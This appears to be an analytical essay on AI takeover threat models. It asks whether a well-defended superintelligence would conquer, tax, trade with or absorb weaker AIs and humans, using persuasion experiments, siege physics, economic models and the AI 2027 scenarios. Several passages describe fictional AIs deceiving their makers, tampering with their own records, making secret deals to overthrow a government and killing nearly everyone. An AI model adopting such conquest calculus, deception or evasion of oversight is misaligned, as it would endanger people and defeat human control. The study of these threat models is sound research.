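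| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Additional effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them produced no significant improvement. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers restricted it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Normally it replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

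In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but after four and a half months any effect on donations was undetectable. When the researchers followed up with people from the first three experiments, usually ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was undetectable.

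Moving someone 13 points on a policy question is a much smaller effect than making them abandon their goals, and nobody has tested whether one superintelligence can persuade another. The results bear more directly on the billion humans who live inside B's defences. If those humans can give B orders, A can try repeatedly to persuade them instead of B. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. Their restricted AI suggests that B could protect its humans by limiting how much A can write to them and how fast. C could cut off contact entirely and lose little, but B's humans might object to having their messages read.

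### Siege

A protected agent also needs energy, matter and a way to get rid of heat. None of the models above includes supplies, and Garfinkel and Dafoe name blockades as a subject for future work.

Suppose B is in space and uses 10^15 watts, about 50 times what humanity uses now. Almost all of this ends up as heat, which B has to radiate away. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, B needs about 2.2 million square kilometres of radiating surface, roughly the area of Greenland. B can't put armour over this surface, because the armour would trap the heat. If A surrounded the surface with objects at 250 kelvin, B would lose heat about half as fast.

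B can at least store fuel. Fusing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, releases about 3.4 × 10^14 joules per kilogram, so B would burn 3 kilograms a second. A century's supply would fit in a cube less than 400 metres across. But B can't store nearly enough cold material to absorb its waste heat for that long, so a besieged agent would have to run hotter or use less power. C could cut its power to a thousandth and do its mathematics slowly, but B would still need enough power to keep its humans alive.

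On a shared planet, A could do similar damage without meaning to. If its machines gave off heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs, they would warm the planet by about 6 °C before any feedbacks, and B's walls wouldn't keep that heat out.

If B surrenders to save its humans, A has overcome its defence, even if no weapon got through. An impregnable defence therefore has to protect the supplies and radiators as well as the computers. But A's radiators are exposed too, and so are the machines it would use for a blockade, which B could shoot at from close by.

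### Can attackers face a dilemma too?

Security specialists often speak of a defender's dilemma, in which the defender must stop every attack but the attacker needs to succeed only once. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. Pulse Augur's *AI security discourse explores attacker's dilemma vs. defender's advantage* summarises a 2026 LessWrong essay by Naci Cankaya, which argues that a multipolar civilisation depends on putting attackers in a dilemma of their own. In his account, an attack with many steps gives the defender many chances to notice it. If each of 50 steps carries a 5 per cent risk of detection, the attacker has a 92 per cent chance of being caught before the end.

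Detection deters only if it leads to something the attacker wants to avoid. Let G be the gain from a successful attack, L the loss if the defender catches the attacker in time, and q the probability of that happening. Attacking is a bad bet if

q > G/(G + L).

When the gain and the loss are equal, a detection rate above 50 per cent is enough. No single ruler has to enforce this if somebody can impose the loss.

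*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues the opposite. It predicts that the spread of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board) would create a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding and making itself more intelligent. Repeated detection doesn't help against a rival that stays hidden until it is ready. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model, a successful attack also disempowers the victim permanently, so the victim gains nothing by detecting it afterwards.

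Impregnable defences create another difficulty for Cankaya's argument, because they limit L. If A keeps nearly everything it values behind its shield, punishment can reach only what is outside. When L is a twentieth of G, deterrence needs a detection rate above 95 per cent. Outsiders would almost certainly notice A taking their land, but they have no way of punishing A for it. The dilemma works best between A, B and C, which all have exposed radiators and collectors, and worst between A and the outsiders, which is the case that matters most in this scenario.

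Even between equals, a modest advantage for attackers could use up a lot of resources. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyses a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small arsenals keep the peace, and worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then takes large arsenals and any war is large. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. If close range gives attackers only a slight advantage, A, B and C may use much of what they have to guard against one another.

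### Impregnable to equals, or to anyone

A defence that B's present equals can't overcome is much easier to build than one that no one will ever overcome. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish between technology that increases the amount of an existing kind of attack, technology that changes how such an attack works, and technology that introduces a new kind. Saturation, where a defender has fixed every flaw it can find or fully guarded every point on its border, protects only against the first. Such a defender is safe from any number of similar attackers, but it may still fall to one that finds flaws it never thought to look for.

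The two kinds of protection would coincide if attack technology had a ceiling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that as AI gets cheaper to train, more actors can reach any given level of performance, while the largest investors stay ahead by reaching higher levels. If performance has a ceiling, the leaders slow down as they approach it and the others catch up. Once B could withstand the best attack that physics allows, no newcomer could launch a stronger one. But the same ceiling would help outsiders reach the best available defence, unless A had absorbed them first.

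Pilz and colleagues also warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so strongly that a stronger AI can't defend against a weaker one. B might secure its own software and still be unable to protect its humans.

B can test its protection against equals by attacking itself with every method it believes A and C have, but it can't test against methods that nobody has invented. To know that its defences would hold against anyone, it would need a proof from the laws of physics or mathematics, and even modern encryption has no such proof.

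## Whether the protected agent would attack, tax or trade

If A's defences hold, it could trade with the outsiders, tax them, or seize and run what they own. Yudkowsky assumes in his story that A seizes everything. But an agent that wants nothing but more resources will do that only if it gains more that way than by trading or taxing.

### How a shield helps the attacker

Suppose that a city is worth 50 to A and that conquering it would use up 10. If the city can fire missiles back and destroy 60 of what A already owns, A loses 20 by attacking. If A has a shield that stops the missiles, A gains 40, so the shield makes the attack worthwhile even though the shield itself can't hurt anyone.

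During the Cold War, people often made this argument for the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles and its rival's defences can stop 100. If the state fires first, 900 missiles get through, so the defences are almost useless. But if the rival fires first and destroys 900 of the missiles on the ground, its defences can stop the 100 that are left. Weak defences can therefore be worth more to a side that strikes first than to one that waits.

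The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Impregnable shields should calm relations between A, B and C, because a first strike gains nothing. An outsider has more reason to worry, because A's shield makes its existing weapons safer for A to use, and the outsider can't tell from the shield alone whether A means to use them.

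Even without the threat of retaliation, A would do better to trade with the city than to conquer it if trade earned 45, since conquest brings only 40.

### The jungle

Most economic models start from property rights and voluntary exchange. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) replaces both with strength. Its model has a fixed stock of goods and a ranking of agents by strength that everyone knows. A stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. The economy is in equilibrium when no agent wants to take anything from a weaker agent or from the unheld goods.

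An equilibrium results if the strongest agent chooses whatever it likes best, the second-strongest then chooses from what is left, and so on. If there are 100 units of food and the four agents, from strongest to weakest, can eat at most 40, 30, 20 and 30, the weakest gets 10. Under standard assumptions this is the only equilibrium. It is also efficient in the economist's sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Rubinstein describes the paper partly as a rhetorical exercise, meant to make economists less complacent when they praise markets for being efficient.

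The model assumes that agents lose nothing by using force and can't form coalitions, and both assumptions matter here. It also limits how much each agent can consume. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without this limit the strongest agent would get everything. They consider that case uninteresting, but it is the one Yudkowsky feared. The model also ranks every pair of agents by strength, so it can't represent A, B and C, who can't take anything from one another.

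They also suggest reading the limits as limits on what an agent can protect. This reading suits A rather well, because A may want the whole solar system but can securely hold only what its shield covers. A newly conquered city is unprotected until A extends the shield to cover it.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) adds a paperclip-maximising AI that starts with no resources to the jungle model. If the AI is stronger than every human, and would still have a use for the last unit of resources when it already had all the others, then it takes everything in the only equilibrium. Gans calls the proof trivial.

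He then makes strength something the AI has to buy. The humans have strengths s from 0 to 1, a human of strength s owns f(s), and reaching strength y costs the AI c(y). After paying for its strength and taking the property of everyone weaker, the AI has

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y).

The AI will take everything if each extra bit of strength brings in more than it costs, that is, if f(s) > c′(s) for every s. Suppose all humans own equal amounts of property, totalling 1. If strength y costs y²/4, the AI takes everything and has three-quarters of the total left after paying that cost. If strength y costs y², the AI stops at y = 1/2 and leaves the stronger half of humanity alone, because robbing them would cost more than they own.

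The AI must also be able to carry out each step with the resources it has already taken. Gans assumes that the first step requires no resources and notes that philosophers usually suppose the AI would start by persuading people or trading services with them.

### A successor it can't control

More surprisingly, Gans finds that a paperclip maker might refuse to become powerful. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in power. That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker and have different goals, so it would take the paperclip maker's resources, just as the paperclip maker would have taken ours. A paperclip maker clever enough to foresee this would never switch the specialist on. It would still use research AIs, which can't seize anything, and would trade for its materials.

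Gans discusses two ways the argument could fail. First, the paperclip maker might design a specialist that wanted only to hand over what it seized. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure it had finished its job, so it might keep gathering power with resources its maker wanted for paperclips. Second, the paperclip maker might be able to improve itself without creating a separate agent, while keeping its goals. In that case the original result returns, and the AI can take everything. Gans says he can't settle in this paper whether such self-improvement is possible.

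Even if he is right, outsiders get little protection from A. The machines that A sends to conquer a city have to be stronger than the city, but not stronger than A. If A's shield holds against all its rivals, it should hold against a much weaker army, provided the army doesn't know the shield's secret flaws. A does risk losing the city, because the army could decide to keep it. An army commanded by a mind nearly as capable as A might also build its own shield there, and A would then have a rival in place of a weaker outsider.

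### Bandits who stay

In the jungle model, the goods already exist and nobody has to produce them. If someone does have to produce them, taking everything this year may leave less to take next year.

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) used this to explain why robbers become governments. When roving bandits take whatever they find, their victims have no reason to produce more than they can hide. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more by taking a regular share. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

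The stationary bandit has what Olson calls an encompassing interest in his subjects' output, because he takes a share of it. If he takes a third of all income, he will spend money on roads or policing until the last dollar raises total income by three dollars. But he will also raise taxes until a further increase would shrink output so much that he collected less. If output falls in proportion to the tax rate, from 100 with no tax to zero at 100 per cent, he collects the most at a rate of 50 per cent. Output is then 50, of which he takes 25 and his subjects keep the other 25.

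If A behaved like this, it would be a dictator, but it wouldn't absorb the outsiders. It would have to defend them against other raiders to protect its tax revenue. In the terms used earlier, this would be patronage rather than a closed multipolar order.

Olson describes cases in which the bandit has no reason for restraint. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. Hunter-gatherer societies had little reason to take captives, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own food to justify the effort of guarding them. Olson likens the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf. But a rancher keeps cattle only while they earn more than any other use of the land would.

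### Selling to someone who could rob you

Olson's subjects survive because their ruler expects to tax them again, but weaker people can sometimes trade even with robbers who may never come back. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) studies late nineteenth-century villages in what is now Angola and its neighbours. Caravans of typically 70 or 80 people came from the coast to collect ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. The caravans controlled the supply of guns and could choose which villages to attack, while the villagers could not defend themselves well or chase a caravan that had robbed them.

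According to Leeson, they traded anyway because the villagers kept very little in stock, leaving the ivory and rubber unharvested. An attack would have yielded almost nothing to steal, so caravans paid in advance with cloth, alcohol or tobacco and came back for the goods months or years later. The villagers soon used up what they had received, so a caravan couldn't easily take it back. Being in debt also made the villagers safer, since the caravan had a reason to keep them alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

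Villages also charged caravans a tribute before trading with them. Suppose a caravan could get 70 by plundering a village and 100 by trading on credit, and valued the delayed 100 at 90 today. It would pay up to 20 to be allowed to trade. Leeson treats the tribute as compensation for the risk that some other caravan would be too impatient to trade and would plunder instead.

Credit worked better when caravans wanted goods such as ivory, which villagers could leave uncollected. It was poor protection from caravans that wanted slaves, because the villagers themselves could be seized, and it also worked badly for livestock. Angola banned the slave trade in 1836 and abolished slavery in 1858, and Leeson notes that credit agreements, rarely mentioned in the first half of the century, became common in the second. That fits his account, but he relied mainly on about 20 European travellers' reports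 from the second half, so the scarcity of earlier mentions may partly reflect a lack of witnesses.

The outsiders' bargaining power depends on whether they resemble ivory hunters or livestock. If A wants work that only they can do, they can refuse to do it until A pays. If A wants their land, metals or computers, refusing to work gives them no such leverage, because those things already exist. The caravans also needed villagers to hunt the elephants, whereas a superintelligence could presumably do such work itself.

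### Three conditions for ruin

The most direct attempt to apply these ideas to superintelligence is Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. Thompson considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. He argues that it will ruin humanity only if three conditions all hold:

- humans can't credibly punish it;
- they can't leave;
- it is short-sighted.

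He starts with a case in which humans can still punish theft. The AI would rather steal than trade, unless it would be punished for stealing. It therefore trades if the humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by leaving it unpunished. Otherwise their threat to punish is a bluff, and the AI steals.

Thompson then supposes the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals of equal strength. If it steals everything, the humans move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory, and the AI's future income falls. The AI may therefore prefer to take a moderate amount, which he calls skimming. In the next version, the humans can't leave. Like Olson's bandit, the AI still has an encompassing interest in them, so it taxes them.

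The condition has the same form in both versions. Let S be what the AI gets in the year it seizes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets in every year if it taxes or skims instead. Let δ be the value it puts on next year's income as a fraction of this year's. The AI holds back if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI holds back from attacking when δ is at least 0.78. A 5 per cent discount rate gives a δ of about 0.95, so an AI with that rate would tax. Thompson expects superintelligences to be patient, because a mind that can back itself up has no natural lifespan.

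His last case uses Leeson's credit arrangement. The AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. The humans produce only what they need to live on, so robbing them is worth less to the AI than ignoring them. If the AI is patient enough, it pays in advance for zinc that they will produce later.

The shield removes most of the first protection the outsiders have against A, because they can't reach what A values most. Other superintelligences might punish A by sabotaging what it keeps outside the shield, but the outsiders can't do this themselves.

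Being able to leave protects people and software more than it protects mines, which can't be moved. Some outsiders could move to B, if B would accept them. Thompson's AI loses when humans leave because it wants what they would have produced. But if A wants the land under their city, it benefits from their departure because it no longer has to remove them.

The third condition is the most doubtful, because Thompson assumes that T is greater than s, meaning that A's yearly income after a complete seizure is lower than its taxes would have been. He gives two reasons: people who have lost everything stop producing much, and the seizure may destroy their labour and equipment. Both are good reasons if A depends on the victims' work. But suppose A puts its own machines on the land and gets 35 a year from it instead of 10. The condition then requires δ to be at least 70/65, which is more than 1,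 so no amount of patience would make A prefer taxation. The more patient A is, the more it gains by seizing the land, because it gets 5 a year more than it would from taxes, forever.

Thompson expects humans to remain useful because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI could produce zinc more efficiently than humans, it might do better to spend its time on interstellar engineering and leave the zinc to them. The principle is sound, but it shows that two parties can gain from trade given the resources each already has, not that the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking the other's land and energy.

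A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. Even if crops turned 1 per cent of the sunlight they received into food, feeding one person would take 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that turned 20 per cent of the same light into electricity would supply 2,000 watts. To be worth keeping for profit alone, a person would have to do more for A than a machine that runs on 2,000 watts. Housing and anything else the person wants would raise that threshold.

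The credit arrangement has the same weakness. An AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, but it can take the ore. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and harms them only as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests humans could pay it to stop. But if it needs nothing from them, they have to pay with resources it could use, and it could take those instead.

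Thompson's standard for avoiding ruin is also low. He writes that an AI might enslave humans and would then give them healthcare and education if this raised their output. Such slaves would survive, but A would have absorbed them.

### Taxing or conquering

This example shows how productive A must be for conquering an outsider to be more profitable than taxing it. Suppose taxation would bring A 4 units a year after collection costs. Conquest would have a one-time cost of 40 units and permanently destroy a tenth of what the outsider's resources could yield. Let Y be what A could get from those resources each year if conquest did no damage, and let A discount future income at 5 per cent a year.

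Taxes of 4 a year forever are worth 4/0.05 = 80 today. Conquest is worth 0.9Y/0.05 − 40, or 18Y − 40. Conquest wins if

18Y − 40 > 80,

so Y must be more than about 6.7. If A could get only 6 a year from the resources, it would do better to collect its 4 and leave the outsider in charge.

That margin of safety is narrower than it may look, because the tax is only part of what the outsider produces. If A takes half, the outsider produces 8 and uses the remaining 4 for its own needs. If A conquered the outsider, it would get that part too. A would prefer conquest if it could get 6.7 from resources that yield 8 for the outsider. To be safe, the outsider has to be at least a fifth more productive than A would be with the same resources.

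For any tax income T, conquest cost K, destroyed fraction d and discount rate r, conquest pays if

Y > (T + rK)/(1 − d).

At a discount rate of 1 per cent the threshold falls to 4.9, and at 20 per cent it rises to 13.3. A short-sighted aggressor is therefore less inclined to attack, which is the opposite of Thompson's result. The results differ because conquest in this example brings expense first and income later, whereas the AI in Thompson's model gets its largest payoff at once. If the outsider also had 60 units of goods that A could seize immediately, conquest would bring in 20 on the first day instead of costing 40. At a 20 per cent discount rate, A would then lose nothing by attacking, even if the land yielded nothing afterwards.

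A long lifespan doesn't guarantee a low discount rate either. If A could use its resources to build machines that doubled in number every year, using 40 units on a war would mean giving up 80 a year later. A would then have good reason to leave a well-defended city alone while it expanded elsewhere, but also to seize anything it could take easily.

The tax income may not last forever. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the outsider completes a shield and stops paying. The taxes are then worth about 40 today instead of 80, and the threshold falls from 6.7 to about 4.4. If the chance is 10 per cent a year, the threshold is about 3.7, which is less than the tax, so A would conquer an outsider even if that meant a smaller yearly income. Outsiders who are close to protecting themselves are therefore in the most danger. A might avoid the war by banning shields and sending inspectors,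 but inspections would use resources and outsiders would have a strong incentive to cheat.

A can also decide asset by asset, though the example treats everything the outsider has as a single unit. The outsiders would then keep whatever A was worst at using. For instance, A could seize a desert where its solar panels would outperform anything the outsiders do there, and keep taxing a city whose people make something it can't.

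Humans probably wouldn't do much better than a superintelligence with the same resources for long. They might have an advantage early on, while A has few robots and human workers are already trained and in place. Their knowledge of their own machines and institutions could also take time to replace. Perhaps A would also want to study how independent minds develop without interference, which it couldn't do if it took them over. The weaker AIs have even less to offer, because A may be able to copy them and pay the copies nothing. In general, a conqueror that holds back for profit will do so only while the outsiders use their resources better than it could. If their advantage disappears after thirty years, A can tax them until then and seize everything afterwards, unless they have secured better terms by then, such as a negotiated merger.

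### Restraint without profit

An agent may also leave outsiders alone because it has no use for what they own. C, for example, needs some computers for its mathematics but not the whole solar system. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, calls such goals resource-satiable and thinks human values are mostly of this kind. People would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

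An agent with a limited goal may still want unlimited resources. As Gans recounts, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be quite certain it had succeeded, so it might use ever more resources to count them again. Each recount would soon add very little certainty. But an agent with far more than it needs would also hardly miss the resources it used in a conquest, so even a tiny gain might be enough reason to attack. Any risk to the paperclips it already had would be a reason to avoid war.

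Even very weak moral concern could lead the agent to spare humans. Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light. An agent that controlled the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its share, so it would spare the people there if it cared about them even slightly more than about that much extra energy. An agent that didn't care about them at all would take that light too. Even an agent that spared them might not treat them as they would like, since one that enjoyed having humans around could keep them as pets.

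This kind of restraint protects outsiders only from the agents that feel it, so C's lack of interest doesn't stop A. But profit gives even the greediest agent a reason to hold back, as long as outsiders are worth more to it intact.

Fear of someone stronger might also restrain a greedy agent. In an unusual version of this idea, Bostrom thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings whose preferences or agreements dominate at the largest scale. These could be advanced civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe, a civilisation running our world as a simulation, gods, or superintelligences that humans build later. Such beings might have norms, much as countries have laws of war.

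Bostrom suggests that members of the host could influence A without reaching it, by predicting what a distant agent would do and acting accordingly in places that the agent cares about. A might also meet a more advanced civilisation one day, or it might already be inside a simulation, in which case no shield could keep out whoever is running it. So A can be safe from B and C and still have reason to worry about its reputation. Bostrom adds that the host might welcome a cooperative newcomer as a trading partner but not a quarrelsome one.

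A would gain so little from taking Earth that even a small chance of punishment could deter it. If it stood to lose everything it had, a one-in-a-billion chance of punishment would outweigh gaining half a billionth more energy. But this holds only if conquest is more likely to be punished than rewarded, and nobody knows what the norms are. Bostrom's paper is a draft that deals largely in possibilities, and it is mainly about what kind of superintelligence humans ought to build. He expects a superintelligence to follow cosmic norms when it has prudential reasons to, but to follow them for moral reasons only if it has moral motives.

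The norms might not favour the weak, either. Bostrom mentions several ways such an order could distribute influence, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy, and more votes for more powerful civilisations. Under either of the last two, A could increase its influence by taking the outsiders' energy.

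## How absorption would work and what the weak could bargain for

When A takes over a weaker AI, it gets the AI's computers, knowledge and any property it controlled. A could wipe the computers and run its own software on them, copy out what the AI knows and delete the rest, or leave the AI running but change its goals. If A would rather not fight, it could buy what the AI owns, or the two could hand control to a new agent that pursues both sets of goals in agreed proportions.

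| Form of absorption | The weaker agent's knowledge | Its goals | Its consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure and deletion | Lost | Lost | Not needed |
| Rewriting | Kept | Replaced | Not needed |
| Copying | Kept, at least in part | Lost | Not needed |
| Purchase | Kept if A buys it | Served only by the payment | Needed |
| Merger | Kept | Kept, with a limited share | Needed |

Some agents wouldn't mind being deleted if it served their goals. A paperclip maximiser values its own survival only because it leads to paperclips, so it should agree to deletion if A could be trusted to make more paperclips than it would have made itself. For the same reason, it can find a merger as good as survival, but having its goals rewritten would be as bad as death. Most people, however, would want to go on living as well as have their goals achieved.

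An AI could copy humans too. AI 2027, a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has an ending in which the winning AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Its robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival. This preserves the information, but the people stay dead unless the AI decides to revive them.

A purchase can leave the seller intact, though perhaps at a poor price. France kept its home territory when it sold Louisiana to the United States. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, notes that military threats made in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon keener to sell. But an AI that sold its only computers would need somewhere else to run, and it would need to be paid in something that A couldn't take back.

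### Why an AI might absorb more than a state would

Human organisations have good reasons to grow. A bigger company spreads its fixed costs over more customers, and a monopoly that merges with its monopoly supplier can stop paying the supplier's markup. Suppose one monopoly makes a part at no cost, another turns it into a product at no further cost, and the number of units sold is 100 minus the price. As separate companies, the first charges 50 for the part, the second charges 75 for the product, and they earn 1,875 between them. After a merger, they charge 50 for the product and earn 2,500.

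Companies stop growing partly because people with different interests have to watch, persuade and bargain with one another. A group of 10 people contains 45 pairs, and a group of 100 contains 4,950. If every worker produces 100 units and every pair wastes 1, the 101st worker adds nothing, because that worker forms 100 new pairs.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that advanced AI would remove most of this waste. If a company's workers are all copies of one AI serving the same person, they have no conflicting interests. They don't need to monitor one another or spend resources proving their loyalty, and no deal between them fails because one side is hiding something. Considering output alone, he sees no reason why one AI and its copies shouldn't run the whole economy. He thinks some countries may well realise this, put everything they own under a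 single AI, and outcompete countries that won't. *AGIs as collectives* adds that developers would have strong incentives to copy an AI many times and to let the copies share what they learn.

If this is right, A has more to gain from expanding than a human empire does. An empire that conquers a province has to govern people who may resent it, through officials with their own ambitions, whereas A can immediately put copies of itself in charge. Exact copies also avoid Gans's problem of a conquering army with different goals, at least until their experiences make them diverge.

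Dai's argument covers only the waste caused by differing values. Copies spread across the solar system still have to wait hours for one another's messages, and an attack that works on one copy will probably work on all of them. The argument also doesn't show that A would win, since B and C can copy themselves too.

It does suggest that, for efficiency, A would wipe or rewrite a foreign mind with its own goals. The savings come from having copies of A do the work, and keeping such a mind intact would bring back the conflicts of interest.

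### The cost of taking in a foreign mind

One objection is that A would have to check what it was absorbing. A captured AI might hide its real goals, or its knowledge might contain a trap. If the AI's skills are worth 10 units to A and a trap could do 10,000 units of damage, a one-in-a-thousand chance that A missed a trap cancels the gain.

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), imagines such an inspection. The US government orders two rival AIs, Agent-4 and Elara-3, to examine each other for hidden goals. Over a week they devise and run hundreds of tests, decode each other's memories and look for deception in each other's internal activity. Elara-3 correctly becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human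 scientists can't tell which of them is right. This is fiction, but the difficulty is plausible, because an examiner has to understand the mind it examines, and people who understand neither mind can't judge the examiner.

A would be in a better position than those scientists, because it is far more capable than the outsiders it absorbs. It could also limit itself to taking what it can check. A can safely accept a mathematical proof from an enemy, and it can test an engine design before using it. Habits of judgement are harder to check, so A might have to do without them.

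Rewriting raises a further difficulty, because A has to know how to give a mind the goals A wants it to have. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 has the equivalent of 300,000 superhuman researchers, each working at 60 times human speed, yet it still struggles to work out what its own goals are when it designs a successor. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, argues that Agent-4 might refuse to build the successor without robust guarantees that the successor would be loyal.

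The difficulty of checking foreign minds makes rewriting and merger less attractive, but A avoids most of it by erasing everything and keeping only the hardware. The difficulty is therefore more often a reason for A to delete outsiders than to leave them alone.

### A merger with its own enforcer

AI 2027 also contains the most detailed account of a merger between superintelligences. In one of its two endings, America's AI, Safer-4, is loyal to its makers, while China's, DeepCent-2, secretly cares only about research and the resources to do more of it. Without telling the Chinese government, DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a deal. Safer-4's side is stronger, so it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let America overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources.

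AI 2027 assumes that the two AIs don't trust each other at all, so they design a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, whatever anyone later orders it to do. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries replace their old chips with these under international inspection. In the other ending, both national AIs are disloyal. They tell the public that Consensus-1 will look after both countries, but it inherits the two AIs' goals and eventually kills nearly everyone.

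This arrangement would protect the two AIs even before all the old chips are replaced. Suppose each side has 100 units of hardware, and one side breaks the treaty when 30 per cent of each side's chips are new. The traitor controls only 70 units and has to fight its own 30 new units as well as the other side's 100.

The arithmetic is much worse for a weak partner. If A has 95 units and an outsider has 5, and strength is proportional to hardware, A can still win a war until about 47 per cent of its chips run the treaty AI. Until then, the outsider depends on A's goodwill. A would also have to let chips that the outsider helped to design inside its shield, and it would be strange for an aggressor to do that for such a small partner. *AI 2027 Response* makes a related criticism of the scenario's second ending, in which the American AI is much more capable than the Chinese one. It finds their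 cooperation implausible because of the gap in power and the difficulty of negotiating. The Chinese AI does have something to offer, though, since it is the only party that understands what the American AI is doing.

The partners also have to say exactly what they are merging. In another post, which he mentions in the one on economies of scale, Wei Dai proposed that AIs could coordinate by merging their utility functions, the formulas by which they rank outcomes. Suppose A wants paperclips, the outsider wants staples, and each item uses the same amount of steel. If the merged agent maximises

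0.95 × paperclips + 0.05 × staples,

it will never make a staple, because every piece of steel scores 19 times as much as a paperclip. If it maximises

0.95 × ln(paperclips) + 0.05 × ln(staples),

it will use 5 per cent of the steel for staples. An outsider that negotiated only over the weights could sign away everything it wanted.

A merger is more likely among A, B and C. None of them can conquer another, so each has something to gain from an agreement, and a joint successor would free the resources they use to guard against one another. If all three merged, the closed multipolar order would become rule by a single agent. They would have consented to that rule, unless the successor's goals drifted from the terms of the merger.

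The AI Futures Project's later scenario also ends with a treaty-enforcing Consensus-1, but this is hardly independent support, because its author says they took the idea from AI 2027 after trying other endings that ran into problems. The author isn't sure whether those endings failed because of how the world works or just because of a lack of imagination.

### What an outsider could get

War destroys things that the two sides could have kept, so rational enemies should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Fearon, a political scientist, made this precise in a simple model. Two sides dispute a prize worth 100. The first wins a war with probability p, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs the sides c₁ and c₂. From war, the first side can expect

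100p − c₁

and the second can expect

100(1 − p) − c₂.

Both sides do better with any division that gives each more than it can expect from war. In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. War costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so each can expect $30 from fighting. Every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is therefore better for both.

Now let A be the first side and an outsider the second. A would win a war with probability 0.95, but would lose 5 by fighting, and the outsider would lose 2. A can therefore expect 95 − 5 = 90 from war, and the outsider can expect 5 − 2 = 3. Both prefer any settlement that gives the outsider between 3 and 10 to war. If A can make a final offer and refuse to discuss it, the outsider will get little more than 3.

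The next table shows how the range moves when one thing at a time changes.

| Situation | Least the outsider would accept | Most A would concede |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 3 | 10 |
| War costs A 20 instead of 5 | 3 | 25 |
| A fifth of the prize is lost if A conquers the outsider | 3 | 29 |
| A is certain to win, but war still costs it 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A is certain to win, and war costs it nothing | 0 | 0 |

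In the last case, the outsider can secure nothing, even if it asks for little. In the others, its share depends on the harm it can do, which A's shield limits, or on the value it can withhold. An outsider whose skills would be lost in a conquest is in the third row, and has the same kind of leverage that might persuade A to tax it instead of conquering it.

Harm and withheld value raise the most that A would concede, but not what the outsider can expect from fighting. The outsider therefore still has to convince A that it would rather fight than accept 3. Fearon notes that small nations, such as the Finns and the Chechens, sometimes fight losing wars to build a reputation for being hard to subdue. That makes sense for a nation that expects to survive its defeat, but an AI that A is about to delete has no use for a reputation unless it cares what happens to its copies or to similar outsiders.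 A also has to consider its own reputation, because if a thousand outsiders are watching, giving 10 to the first may mean giving 10 to all of them.

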